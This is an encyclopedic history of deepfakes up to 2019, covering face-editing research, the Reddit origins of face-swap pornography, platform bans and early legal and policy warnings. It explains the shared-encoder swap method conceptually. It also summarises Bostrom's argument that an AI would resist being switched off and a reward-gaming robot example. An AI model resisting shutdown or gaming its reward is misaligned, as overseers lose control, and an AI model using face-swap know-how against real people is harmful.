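# Deepfakes, GPT-2 and the first fears about the misuse of synthetic media

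## Synthetic media and the fears about AI before late 2017

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that a machine-learning system has produced or altered. Examples include a portrait of a person who never existed and a news clip in which software has redrawn the speaker's mouth to fit other words. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a synthetic video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word dates only from the end of 2017. By then, researchers had spent twenty years on software that alters faces in film, but people who worried about artificial intelligence mostly worried about other things. The spread of face-swapped video from late 2017 changed their minds, as did the decision by OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, to hold back a text generator called GPT-2 in February 2019.

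A generative model trains on examples and then produces new examples of the same kind. After training on many thousands of photographs of cats, it can draw a cat that nobody photographed. A classifier only sorts what it receives, for example into images with and without cats. Both kinds of system store what they have learned in model weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Someone who copies the weights of a voice-imitating program can run and modify it at home, even against its makers' wishes.

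Misuse is harm caused by a person who deliberately uses a system for a bad purpose. A swindler who uses a speech generator to imitate a company director's voice on the telephone and get a payment approved is misusing it. If the same generator garbles the name of a drug and a nurse gives the wrong one as a result, the harm is an accident.

### How the generators work

An autoencoder is a neural network (a stack of simple calculations whose weights come from training) with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code alone. During training, a program compares the rebuilt image with the original and adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce the difference. The code is far too short to hold every pixel, so the network can do well only if the code keeps what varies most from picture to picture. With many pictures of one face,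 that tends to be the turn of the head, the expression and the light, and the decoder supplies the rest. The first deepfakes used a slightly modified version of this design.

The computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network in 2014. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores how likely each image in a mix of real photographs and generated ones is to be real. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the scores its images receive, and adjusts the discriminator's weights when it scores an image wrongly. Nobody has to specify what makes a face look real. The same method complicates automatic detection, because a generator can also train against a program built to detect fakes.

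A language model predicts the next piece of a text, which may be a word or part of a word. Given "the judge sentenced him to five", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "years" and a very low one to "bananas". To write, the software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose, but no step checks whether the prose is true. The models of 2017 tended to become incoherent within a few sentences. That June, researchers, most of them at Google, published a new network design called the transformer, which made it practical to train much larger models, including GPT-2, on much more text.

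### Twenty years of altered faces

The makers of the film *Forrest Gump* had put new words into the mouths of Kennedy and Nixon by slowly altering old footage by hand. Bregler, Covell and Slaney (1997) set out to automate this work in *Video Rewrite*. Their system took footage of a person talking and changed the mouth movements to match a new soundtrack. It divided the old speech into overlapping runs of three speech sounds, searched them for the closest match to each run in the new soundtrack, and blended the matching images of the mouth and chin into the background film. The team used eight minutes of footage of a woman reading a fairy tale. They judged the result excellent, but relied on an informal panel because no accepted measure existed.

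Bregler and colleagues also used two minutes of footage of President John F. Kennedy speaking during the Cuban missile crisis to make him appear to say "Read my lips" and "I never met Forrest Gump". With so little footage, the software found the right run of sounds only 6 percent of the time, and the lips fluttered. The researchers intended the technique for film dubbing, teleconferencing and special effects.

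The first system that could transfer expressions from one face to another live, in 2015, needed a camera that measures depth as well as colour, so it could not alter clips from YouTube. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a conference in 2016, needed only an ordinary webcam. It films an actor and transfers the actor's expressions to the face in any other video, such as a YouTube clip, at about 28 frames a second.

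The software fits a three-dimensional face model to both people. The model separates a face's fixed shape and skin colour from its expression, which it describes with 76 numbers. The program measures how the actor's expression has changed, applies a matching change to the target, searches the target's own footage for a mouth that fits, and then redraws the face using its estimate of the scene's lighting. It does not change the voice. It handled beards, long hair and hard shadows poorly, and short or static target clips provided too few mouth images to choose from. The team's clips included footage of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Thies and colleagues wanted it to be "virtually impossible to notice the manipulations", and proposed using the system for dubbing and for video calls in which a speaker's face would match a translator's words.

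The following year another group removed the need for an actor. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) took a recording of Obama's voice and an existing clip of him, and changed the clip so that his mouth moved in time with the recording. A neural network turned the sound into the outline of the lips, a second stage built a detailed image of the mouth and chin around that outline, and a third blended the image into the clip. The network's output lagged the sound by a fifth of a second, because speakers begin to shape their mouths before anything is audible, and this delay improved the results a good deal.

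The network was tiny by later standards, with roughly 22,600 weights, calculated from the dimensions in the paper, against 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. The team collected 300 of Obama's weekly addresses, 17 hours in all, and needed about two weeks on ten cluster machines to prepare them, while training took two or three hours on one graphics card. The synthetic Obama had a blurry tongue and occasionally a double chin, and his manner did not always suit the words. Some viewers thought he looked too upbeat in a speech about the Orlando shooting.

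In nearly all their tests, Suwajanakorn and colleagues used words that Obama had really spoken, moved from one setting to another. In the University of Washington's press release *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017), Steven Seitz said that the team had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into someone's mouth, and that one could not take just anyone's voice and turn it into an Obama video. The second claim needs some qualification, because the team had run the system on a voice impressionist and reported in the paper that the lip movements still looked reasonable, if somewhat worse. The main obstacles to using the system for a false speech were therefore the team's own restraint and the need for a decent impressionist.

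A convincing artificial voice would have removed the need for a human mimic. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a speech editor that let a user type words and hear them in the voice of a recorded speaker. But Adobe had not released it by the summer of 2017, and CereProc's *Fake news, VoCo, Obama and Hillary Clinton* (2017) called the claim that VoCo needed only twenty minutes of speech hard to verify. CereProc sells speech synthesis itself, so it had both a reason to doubt a rival's claim and the expertise to assess it.

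### What counted as an AI harm

The leading accounts of what could go wrong with AI had little to do with synthetic media. The most famous concerned loss of control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people, with a goal that did not match theirs, would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would help with almost any goal. On his argument, such a machine would be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm, for example if its only goal was to make paperclips.

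*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought the worry closer to existing technology. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to value vases, or cover a mess instead of clearing it up because its reward depends on seeing no mess. The paper mentioned misuse only in a list of related concerns that it left to others.

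A second debate was about decisions that were already affecting people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, using the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both statements could be true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can have both the same error rates and the same meaning for each group. The dispute therefore became about which kind of fairness a court owes a defendant.

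Most of the other fears about AI concerned weapons and jobs. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and newspapers repeated the figure for years.

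In nearly all of these accounts, the harm comes from something a system does or decides: a robot breaks things, a score keeps a man in jail, a drone fires, or a machine takes over a job. On this view, a sentence or picture produced by a system could hardly hurt anyone unless somebody based a decision on it. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, where the content was plainly the problem. Microsoft withdrew Tay from Twitter in March 2016, within a day of its launch, after users had got it to post racist abuse. Most commentators treated this as an embarrassing accident, although the users had acted on purpose.

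### "Fake news" and the first reactions

Deceptive content was a major public worry in those years, but it had little to do with AI. During the 2016 American presidential election, websites published invented stories as news, including a report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Some of the sites belonged to young people in the Macedonian town of Veles who wanted the advertising income. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Russian government had run a campaign to influence the election. People called all of this "fake news", and soon also used the term to insult reporting they disliked. Humans wrote the stories, and the blame fell on social networks, foreign governments and gullible readers. It is unclear how much the stories mattered. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated in 2017 that the average American adult had seen perhaps one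 or a few of them.

The new face tools arrived in this climate, and some writers made the connection immediately. *How to get a politician to say just what you want to hear* (2016), published in March by the security company Sophos, described Face2Face as a long step towards a world in which politicians say whatever "some malefactor" wants, but conceded that this world had not quite arrived. By July 2017, the link to fake news was common. IFLScience's *This New Algorithm Can Literally Put Words In Your Mouth* (2017) opened its report on the Obama system with that link, and in The Next Web's *New lip-sync tech generates scary-accurate video using audio clips* (2017), the writer professed to be "very afraid".

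The Economist's *Fake news* (2017) began with a video by the German artist Mario Klingemann, in which the singer Françoise Hardy, then 73, looks about 20 and speaks with the voice of Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump. The example was clever but hardly alarming, since nobody could have mistaken the clip for a real interview.

The research had drawn press attention and some alarm before late 2017. The Face2Face team's own page, *Demo of Face2Face* (2016), lists coverage by Stern, Wired, Die Zeit and the Sydney Morning Herald, among others. These were mostly stories about a striking demonstration, and the worry in them was about the future, probably because the demonstrations had no victims and the public had no simple program for making their own. The clips showed presidents and film stars, and their makers announced each one as synthetic. A forger who wanted a full false speech also needed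 a voice, and had to find an impressionist or wait for something like VoCo.

The Face2Face team compared its work to cinema, pointing out in a note to its demonstration video that films had contained computer-generated images for over thirty years. The note, reproduced in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Face2Face*, added that the team was also working on ways to detect edits. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, of the Obama project, said in a radio interview that people will become more sceptical if they know the technology exists, as The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, later reported. Justus Thies similarly told The Register, in *Uh oh! Here's yet more AI that creates creepy fake talking heads* (2018), that public awareness was one reason for publishing the research.

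This argument has some merit, because a public that has never heard of altered video is easier to fool with it. But general scepticism doesn't help a viewer identify which clip is false, and it does very little for the person whose face is in the clip. The press was concerned about politicians, who have spokesmen to respond for them. An anonymous commenter in the HN Theater collection, writing at an unknown date but apparently before the word "deepfake" was in use, imagined a high school girl as the target. Her former boyfriend gathers her YouTube videos, builds a copy of her face and voice, and posts a fake video in which she appears to say, in sexual detail, how much she misses him.

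## Face-swapped video spreads from one Reddit account, 2017 to 2018

The first known targets of home-made face-swapped video were actresses and singers. In late 2017 a user of the discussion site Reddit who called himself "deepfakes" began posting short pornographic clips in which a film star's face replaced the performer's. He posted them on r/CelebFakes, a member-run forum, or subreddit, where people had for years shared still photographs of porn performers with famous faces pasted on.

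In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a former Vice journalist recalls getting a Twitter message from someone who had seen one of the clips, which showed the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*. Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, tracked down the maker and published the first detailed report on 11 December 2017. The etymological entry *deepfake* (2026) quotes her judgment that the clip would not fool "anyone who looks closely", because the face sometimes slid out of place, but that it seemed believable at a glance. She was more struck that one person had apparently made it with free software and without a special effects studio.

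Cole later wrote in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) that the man had called himself "just a programmer who has an interest in machine learning" and had stopped answering her messages once his clips became famous.

His screen name combined "fake" with "deep learning", the usual term for training neural networks with many layers. Two days after Cole's first article, a Twitter user linked to it with the hashtag #DeepFake. On 24 January 2018, Cole used "deepfake" as an ordinary noun for this kind of pornography. By 21 February, ten weeks after that first article, a post on the legal blog Lawfare was using it for any realistic digital impersonation, in sound, images or video.

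Accounts differ on when r/deepfakes, the forum named after him, began. Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates it to 2 November 2017. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans set it up in the weeks after Cole's December report. The Register, a technology news site, wrote in late January that the forum had appeared two months earlier and credited the user "deepfakes" himself with creating it, in an article reproduced in Zeus News' *FYI*. November is the safer date because two of the three accounts support it. In December Cole found his work popular only on the older forum, so she may have missed a new one with few members.

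### One encoder and two decoders

The survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) credits the Reddit user with a variant of the autoencoder that has one encoder, E, and two decoders instead of the usual one. Decoder D_A is for the performer in an existing film, and D_B is for the person whose face will replace the performer's.

A colour image 64 pixels wide and 64 high has 4,096 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 12,288 in total. If the encoder can pass on only 1,024 numbers, the decoder must rebuild the face from a twelfth of the original amount. It can still do this well because the pixels of a face depend on one another. For example, a lamp on the left brightens thousands of pixels on that side together, and a few numbers can describe the lighting for all of them.

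Training alternates between the two people. The program puts a picture of A, x_A, through the encoder and A's decoder, and compares the result with the original. It then does the same with a picture of B, using B's decoder. The aim is to get

D_A(E(x_A)) close to x_A, and D_B(E(x_B)) close to x_B.

*Celeb-DF* (2019), which introduced a collection of deepfakes for testing detectors, describes the usual measure of error as the absolute difference between the original and rebuilt faces. If the red value of a pixel is 200 in the photograph and 188 in the copy, that number is off by 12. The program averages these differences over all 12,288 numbers and adjusts the weights to reduce the average. A picture of A changes E and D_A, and a picture of B changes E and D_B, so the encoder learns from both people while each decoder learns to draw only one.

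To make the swap, the software encodes a frame showing A and gives the code to the wrong decoder:

D_B(E(x_A)).

The output is B's face with A's expression, angle and lighting. A simplified code might have two numbers, one for the turn of the head in degrees and one for how far the mouth is open, from 0 to 1. A picture of A facing 20 degrees to the left with her mouth half open becomes (−20, 0.5). D_A turns these numbers into A in that position. D_B was trained only to draw B, so it turns the same numbers into B in that position. The numbers don't identify the person, and don't need to, because each decoder's weights already store what its own person looks like. Space in the code is limited, so including identity would leave less room for what changes from picture to picture.

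This exchange would not work with two autoencoders trained separately. One might store the turn of the head as its first number and the other the opening of the mouth, so B's decoder would use a head turn of −20 to set the mouth. A shared encoder pushes both decoders towards interpreting the numbers in the same way. In a real network, nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, and most of them have no neat label.

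The equations don't guarantee that any of this will happen. Training never scores a swap, because there is no photograph of B making exactly A's expression under A's lighting to compare it with. In principle the network could encode pictures of A and B in separate regions of the code, rebuild both faces perfectly and still produce useless swaps. *MesoNet* (2018), a paper on detecting such videos, describes the separation of expression from facial shape as the intuition behind the method and says only that it "may" occur. It usually occurred well enough, probably because an open mouth looks much the same on most faces. Makers also warped the training pictures at random, which, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, helps the network fit one person's face to head shapes it has not seen.

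The network draws only a small square of face. Other software finds and straightens the face in every frame, then turns the new face back to the original position, trims it and smooths the edges. The hair, body and surroundings stay as they were. Unlike Face2Face, which changed only a person's expression, this method kept the expression and changed the identity, so makers didn't need an actor. They didn't need a voice impressionist either, since most of the clips Cole watched were silent or only seconds long.

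### What the method could not do

The photographs of A and B did not have to match, so pictures from social media would do. But according to The Register, the maker needed hundreds or thousands of them, and then several hours of training on a home computer. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of later techniques, points out that the original method needs fresh training for each new pair of people.

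Most of the visible faults follow from the design. If the network draws a face of 64 by 64 pixels and the face in the film fills 256 by 256, the software must stretch each pixel to cover sixteen, and the face looks blurred beside a sharp neck. The network also draws each face without reference to the previous frame, so small differences between frames appear as flicker. A hand or a strand of hair across the face could ruin a frame. *MesoNet* describes the large blurred patches, doubled outlines and unswapped faces that resulted.

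Users knew these limits. One wrote that the method worked only for simple videos "without too much head movement", according to International Business Times UK's *Deepfakes*. Vice's *"Deepfake" videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing* reported that Gadot's eyes never blinked in the first clip. One would expect this from a network trained mostly on publicity pictures, since few people have their eyes shut in them. Forum members posted their failures, including faces that twisted into masks, so others could learn from them.

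None of this protected the women much. Cole noticed that a small, low-resolution clip hid many of the errors. Even an obviously fake video can humiliate the woman whose face it shows if people recognise her.

### From research code to FakeApp

The man who made the first clips could program, and at first anyone who wanted to copy him had to know how to program too. On 8 January 2018, a Reddit account called "deepfakeapp" announced FakeApp, a desktop program for making face swaps, according to an online slide presentation hosted by Better Internet for Kids, a European online-safety initiative. The program guided users through the whole process without requiring them to read or write code. Its maker told The Register that he or she wanted to bring the technology to people without a technical background, and denied being the user "deepfakes", though the two seem to have cooperated to some degree.

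The Register wrote that FakeApp ran on the first user's algorithms, which is likely but unproven. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), a study of online videos, lists FakeApp's method as unknown and only rumoured to follow the shared-encoder design.

In early January, Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Cole that the technique was still fairly hard to use and that this difficulty would not last "more than a year or two". In her second report, on 24 January, Cole wrote that it had barely lasted two months.

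The number of people making these videos is harder to establish. Cole counted dozens of users experimenting with them. Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018), which summarised her report two days later, referred to "thousands". The larger figure may reflect the forum's followers, who numbered more than 17,000 that week and nearly 90,000 a fortnight later. Most forum subscribers only look at what others post. Press coverage, including articles that condemned the clips, probably brought in many of them.

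FakeApp's maker also promised a version in which a user would pick a video, download a ready-made network for a particular face and press one button. The existing method could not easily do this, since a network trained on one pair of people would not work well for a new performer. Still, the promise shows that the developer wanted to remove any remaining need for skill or patience.

Some users made harmless things. One combined Hitler with Mauricio Macri, the president of Argentina. Another recreated the young Princess Leia from the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*, Cole's example in December of work that took a big studio. FakeApp's maker told The Register that the amateur version was almost identical to the original, and The Register's paraphrase made the stronger claim that it was better than the work of Hollywood's artists. Both comparisons overstate what the program could do, because a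 face swap starts from a scene that other people have already lit, acted and filmed.

Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, told Motherboard that the change was that the technology was "now available to everybody, or will be". Film studios had been able to put one person's face on another's body for years, but they had lawyers, budgets and reputations to protect, and so faced far more restraint than an anonymous man with a gaming computer.

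### From film stars to women the makers knew

Famous women were convenient targets because the network needed many pictures. Cole told NPR (2018) that this made celebrities and porn performers easy to use, and that it would do the same for politicians. Users of the new tools soon noticed that many private people had also put hundreds of photographs of themselves online by 2018.

Within weeks of the first report, Motherboard found that people had moved from film stars to making videos of women they knew. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018) describes how they collected photographs from social media accounts and used websites that match a face to similar-looking porn performers. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* mentions classmates and former partners among the targets, and a later Vice podcast page mentions users' high school girlfriends.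 These reports rest on forum posts and chat messages, so they cannot show how common the practice was.

Private women were in a worse position than celebrities. A film star has a publicist, and most viewers will guess that a pornographic video of her is fake. They won't assume this about a student or an office worker, and the people likely to see her video are her family, colleagues and friends. Cole spoke to a woman with a modest YouTube following who learned of her deepfake when her viewers, many of them of middle-school age, asked whether it was really her.

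A forum member using the name Gravity_Horse wrote a defence of the hobby, which Sophos News quotes at length. He admitted that it was "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding" to the women, but argued that the technology was better off with "benign porn creators" than with blackmailers. He also argued that Photoshop had existed for years without flooding the courts with false evidence, and that fakes would even weaken revenge porn, because a woman could dismiss a genuine video as false.

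His comparison with Photoshop is fair for the courts, where the expected flood of faked evidence had not come. The case for benign creators fails, because a free program is as available to blackmailers as to hobbyists. The last argument is partly right, since doubt about video can help a woman whose former partner leaks a real one, but it offers little to somebody who never made a video. The YouTuber's young viewers did doubt what they saw, and she was close to tears when she told Cole about it.

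Cole asked the first user whether he worried that his hobby might hurt people. He replied that any technology could do harm, and that it was not a bad thing for more ordinary people to take up machine learning.

### The platforms respond

On 26 January 2018 the chat service Discord closed a group that was sharing the videos, reportedly after the news site Business Insider had asked about it (Sophos News, 2018). By the end of the month Gfycat, which hosted many of the short silent clips that Reddit users linked to, had begun deleting them without notice. One user suspected a copyright claim. Another objected that Gfycat had also removed clips of little-known Japanese singers and even botched clips that resembled nobody, which suggested a deliberate purge. Gfycat confirmed to Gizmodo that it was removing the clips deliberately.

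Jezebel's *'Deepfake' Pornography Has Been Banned From Reddit* and The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) together reported that Twitter and Pornhub announced bans on Tuesday 6 February. Reddit closed r/deepfakes at about 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, 58 days after Cole's first article.

The companies had to decide which rule the videos broke. Reddit already prohibited nude or sexual images of people "taken or posted without their permission". A deepfake, though, puts one person's face on another person's naked body, without anyone having photographed the first person naked. Gfycat had no specific rule on revenge porn and relied instead on its right to remove anything it found objectionable.

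Gizmodo suggested that victims might use copyright law against people who copied their photographs. This was a weak remedy, since copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, and copyright law treats the harm as the theft of a photograph. Reddit's new rule addressed the harm more directly by covering sexual images apparently made or posted without the subject's permission, "including depictions that have been faked", as quoted by Sophos News.

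Reddit also applied the new rule to older forums, including r/CelebFakes, where the first deepfakes had appeared. Its members had posted edited photographs of celebrities for years without losing their forum. The women in those photographs had not consented either, but the new clips looked more real, and journalists were asking about them. Reddit left up several offshoots that allowed face swaps but not pornography, such as r/SFWdeepfakes ("safe for work").

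Enforcement was uneven. In April 2018 Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed found more than 70 such videos on Pornhub by searching the site for "deepfake", according to The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018). To prepare for the bans, some makers had been recommending Russian social networks before Reddit acted, and others had set up new Discord channels and their own websites.

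*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind this kind of abuse, reports that many former members of r/deepfakes gathered on a dedicated site that combined a video library with a forum for makers. The bans probably kept some people from coming across the videos by chance, but they could not remove the software from its users' computers. Nor was the dedicated site run by a general-purpose company that could be embarrassed into taking the videos down.

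A small trade grew up around these communities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) reported that makers charged about $20 for a video, and that one request for a fake came with 491 photographs of the woman. Customers no longer had to train a network themselves. In 2019, programs followed that needed only a single photograph.

### Cole's argument and the case of Rana Ayyub

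By the spring of 2018, most of the coverage was about "fake news". Journalists and commentators asked what would happen if somebody faked a video of Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons. Cole argued in her essay for Vice that the technology had begun as a way for men to do as they liked with women's bodies, and that the press had skipped over sex and consent. In her account, the makers belonged to older online communities that already treated women as images to collect and trade, and better software only improved the images.

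The order of events supports her. The first clips were pornographic, and they appeared on a forum that already existed for faked pictures of famous women. In a 2019 count, pornography still made up the great majority of deepfake videos online. Her claim holds up well as an account of who first used face swapping at home, and for what. It is weaker if it concerns the technology itself, because autoencoders came out of ordinary research, and the academic work on altering faces was aimed at film dubbing and video calls.

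Cole also drew attention to the porn performers whose bodies appeared in these videos, whom almost everyone else left out. They had agreed to the original films but not to the altered ones. When Cole showed one performer an early deepfake, the performer asked about the property rights of people who work hard for a living in porn and whose videos others steal and misuse.

In April 2018, the sexual and political uses of face-swapped video came together in India. Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist and critic of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, had spoken out against some of its politicians for supporting men accused of raping and murdering an eight-year-old girl in Kashmir. In a HuffPost essay that November, she wrote that forged tweets in her name appeared first, and then a pornographic video with her face on it spread over WhatsApp and other networks. People published her telephone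 number alongside the video, and strangers sent her sexual messages. The claim that the video was a deepfake seems to rest on her account and press reports, without a published technical examination.

Ayyub saw immediately that the woman was not her, because the woman's hair was straight and hers is curly, but she was abused all the same. She went to hospital with palpitations, the police were reluctant to take her complaint, and she wrote that she had since become more cautious about what she posted online. In May, a group of United Nations human rights experts called on the Indian government to protect her. The video was likely meant to shame a political journalist into silence, and by her own account it partly succeeded, though it contained no false speech and no claim about policy.

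## Warnings about politics and the first laws, 2018 to 2019

In February 2018, two weeks after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, researchers and lawyers published the two best-known early warnings about synthetic media. They saw the pornographic clips mainly as a sign of worse to come, and were more worried about elections, diplomacy and the value of video as evidence.

### A report on deliberate misuse

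In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined deliberate misuse, which earlier work on accidents and biased systems had mostly left aside. The group of 26 included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Peter Eckersley, who had told Cole how long face swapping would stay difficult. They considered only technology that existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years.

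Much of their argument is about the cost of labour. In spear phishing, a swindler studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. These messages work better than ordinary spam, but researching and writing them takes skilled work, so attackers save them for valuable targets. If software did that work, attackers could send convincing messages to many people. More people could afford to attack, and ordinary people would become worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues also expected the tools to spread quickly, because AI researchers usually published their methods and others often reproduced a new algorithm within weeks.

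They applied the same reasoning to politics. In one of their scenarios, realistic videos show heads of state making inflammatory remarks they never made. In others, software sends personalised false messages to voters in swing districts, identifies influential people for propagandists to bribe or mislead, or floods a network with so much noise that accurate reports are hard to find. They based their account of automated persuasion on existing advertising. Public social media profiles already gave a fair idea of a person's character, so a more capable system might write the message that would work best on each reader and choose the best moment to send it.

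The group thought that in early 2018 genuine recording still had an advantage over forgery. A good video usually settled an argument about what had happened, and investigators had used video to document war crimes in Syria. The group expected better forgeries to weaken such evidence and help people deny true accusations. Authoritarian governments might benefit most, since citizens who cannot establish the facts have less evidence to challenge the official version.

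There was less evidence for the political scenarios than for the hacking ones. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many recipients to click on a link. For politics, Brundage and colleagues cited widespread automated accounts, but conceded that nobody knew how much these influenced opinion. They described their scenarios as illustrations, not definite forecasts.

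Deepfakes appeared while the group was writing, and the paper gives them one paragraph. That paragraph presents the Reddit clips as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see, and the websites' bans as evidence that companies can slow the spread of a tool. It doesn't discuss the harm to the women. Elsewhere, the group suggested that researchers consider assessing the risks of some work before publishing it, which was an unusual idea in a field that prized openness. OpenAI tried a version of this a year later.

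### Chesney and Citron's argument

The other warning came from two American law professors, Robert Chesney of the University of Texas and Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland. They set out their case on the blog Lawfare on 21 February 2018 and expanded it into an article, *Deep Fakes*, which they circulated as a draft that July and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019.

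They began by claiming that machine learning was making false video and audio more realistic and harder to disprove. They cited the University of Washington's Obama system and generative adversarial networks, which they expected to keep improving the fakes.

They then argued that this ability would reach almost everyone. Few people can use a dangerous technology that depends on a scarce material, such as plutonium, but making a deepfake depends mostly on knowledge, which academics and companies have good reasons to share. As an example, they described a New York Times reporter who used FakeApp with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, and he needed experienced help to make a convincing video of himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel. The example supports their claim about access better than their claim about quality.

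Chesney and Citron next argued that a few broadcasters and newspapers had once decided what reached the whole country, but now anyone could publish. People also tend to pass on what is new, alarming or agreeable to their side. For this they relied on a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, which found that false stories were 70 percent more likely to be shared than true ones. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which may not be typical.

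Finally, they argued that the available remedies were too slow or too weak. A clip released the night before an election can sway voters before anyone disproves it. The forensics expert Hany Farid thought that software able to tell real from fake conclusively was decades away. A victim can sue for defamation, but only after identifying the maker, who may live abroad. An American law known as Section 230 protects the websites that spread the clip from most liability for what their users post.

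If all these claims are true, deepfakes are likely to cause serious harm, though the claims don't show how soon or how often. The Lawfare post lists possibilities such as a fake video of soldiers murdering civilians or a fake announcement that a missile is about to hit Los Angeles. The article opens with a real case from March 2018, when someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, who was campaigning for gun control. She had torn up a shooting target, but the altered picture showed her tearing up the US Constitution. Many people believed it, even though the forgery was poor and the original was easy to find. The fake apparently took only ordinary photo editing, so it is better evidence for Chesney and Citron's claims about audiences than for their claims about machine learning.

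### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's most influential idea was that deepfakes would make genuine recordings easier to deny. Suppose a bystander films a mayor taking an envelope of cash from a builder. Once everyone in town has heard of deepfakes, the mayor can say that a computer made the video instead of having to explain the envelope. He doesn't need any software, and he only has to persuade the supporters who would like to believe him. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In their 2018 draft, the section on it is titled "Beware the Cry of Deep-Fake News".

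The liar's dividend depends on how much people have heard about fakes, and hardly at all on how many fakes exist. Public warnings can therefore increase it, as Chesney and Citron recognised. The Face2Face and Obama system researchers had defended their work partly by saying that awareness would protect people. But while awareness may make people harder to fool with a false video, it may also make it easier to persuade them that a real one is fake.

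In 2018 the argument that deepfakes would make real recordings easier to deny was based on incentives, with little data behind it. Politicians had disowned recordings before deepfakes were widely known. In November 2017 the New York Times reported that Trump had privately questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women, was authentic, a year after he had apologised for it. One successful denial cannot show that deepfakes helped, because the same people might have believed it anyway. Researchers later ran experiments to measure the effect.

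Chesney and Citron also worried that a politician or executive afraid of deepfakes might pay a company to record her movements and conversations all day, so that she could prove where she had been. Employers might then require their staff to use such a service, and the police could demand the records. They thought this market could greatly reduce privacy while disproving only a few forgeries.

### The videos of 2018 and 2019

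On 17 April 2018 BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site, published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump and side with the villain of the film *Black Panther*. Partway through, the director Jordan Peele appears beside him, speaking the same words and imitating Obama's voice. According to BuzzFeed, the makers ran FakeApp, a machine-learning program, for about 56 hours with help from a professional editor, so a good political deepfake still took an impressionist and some skilled work. The video was a warning about deepfakes and explained how it was faked. It became a standard example in talks and news reports, and probably introduced more people to the subject than any hostile clip had.

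The case of Gabon was more serious, though it probably involved no deepfake. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months, and many people suspected that he was gravely ill or dead. At New Year 2019 the government released a video of him giving his traditional address. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes how people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called the video a deepfake because Bongo looked odd in it. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with the president. The coup failed within hours. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo later appeared in public after what his government called a severe stroke.

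A stroke could explain how the president looked in the video. The idea of a deepfake may have deepened the distrust, but the video itself already gave soldiers who wanted to remove a sick president a reason to act. The case also doesn't quite fit the liar's dividend, because the people who called the video fake were not trying to escape blame for what it showed and may well have believed what they said.

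A Malaysian case from June 2019 comes closer to an example of the liar's dividend. A sex video allegedly showed the economics minister, Azmin Ali, with another man, in a country where gay sex is a crime. A rival minister's aide said that the video was real and that he was the other man. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a fake meant to ruin him. Foreign experts found no sign of manipulation, but that does not establish who is in the video. Azmin's denial does not show whether he was lying, so the case cannot count as proof of the dividend.

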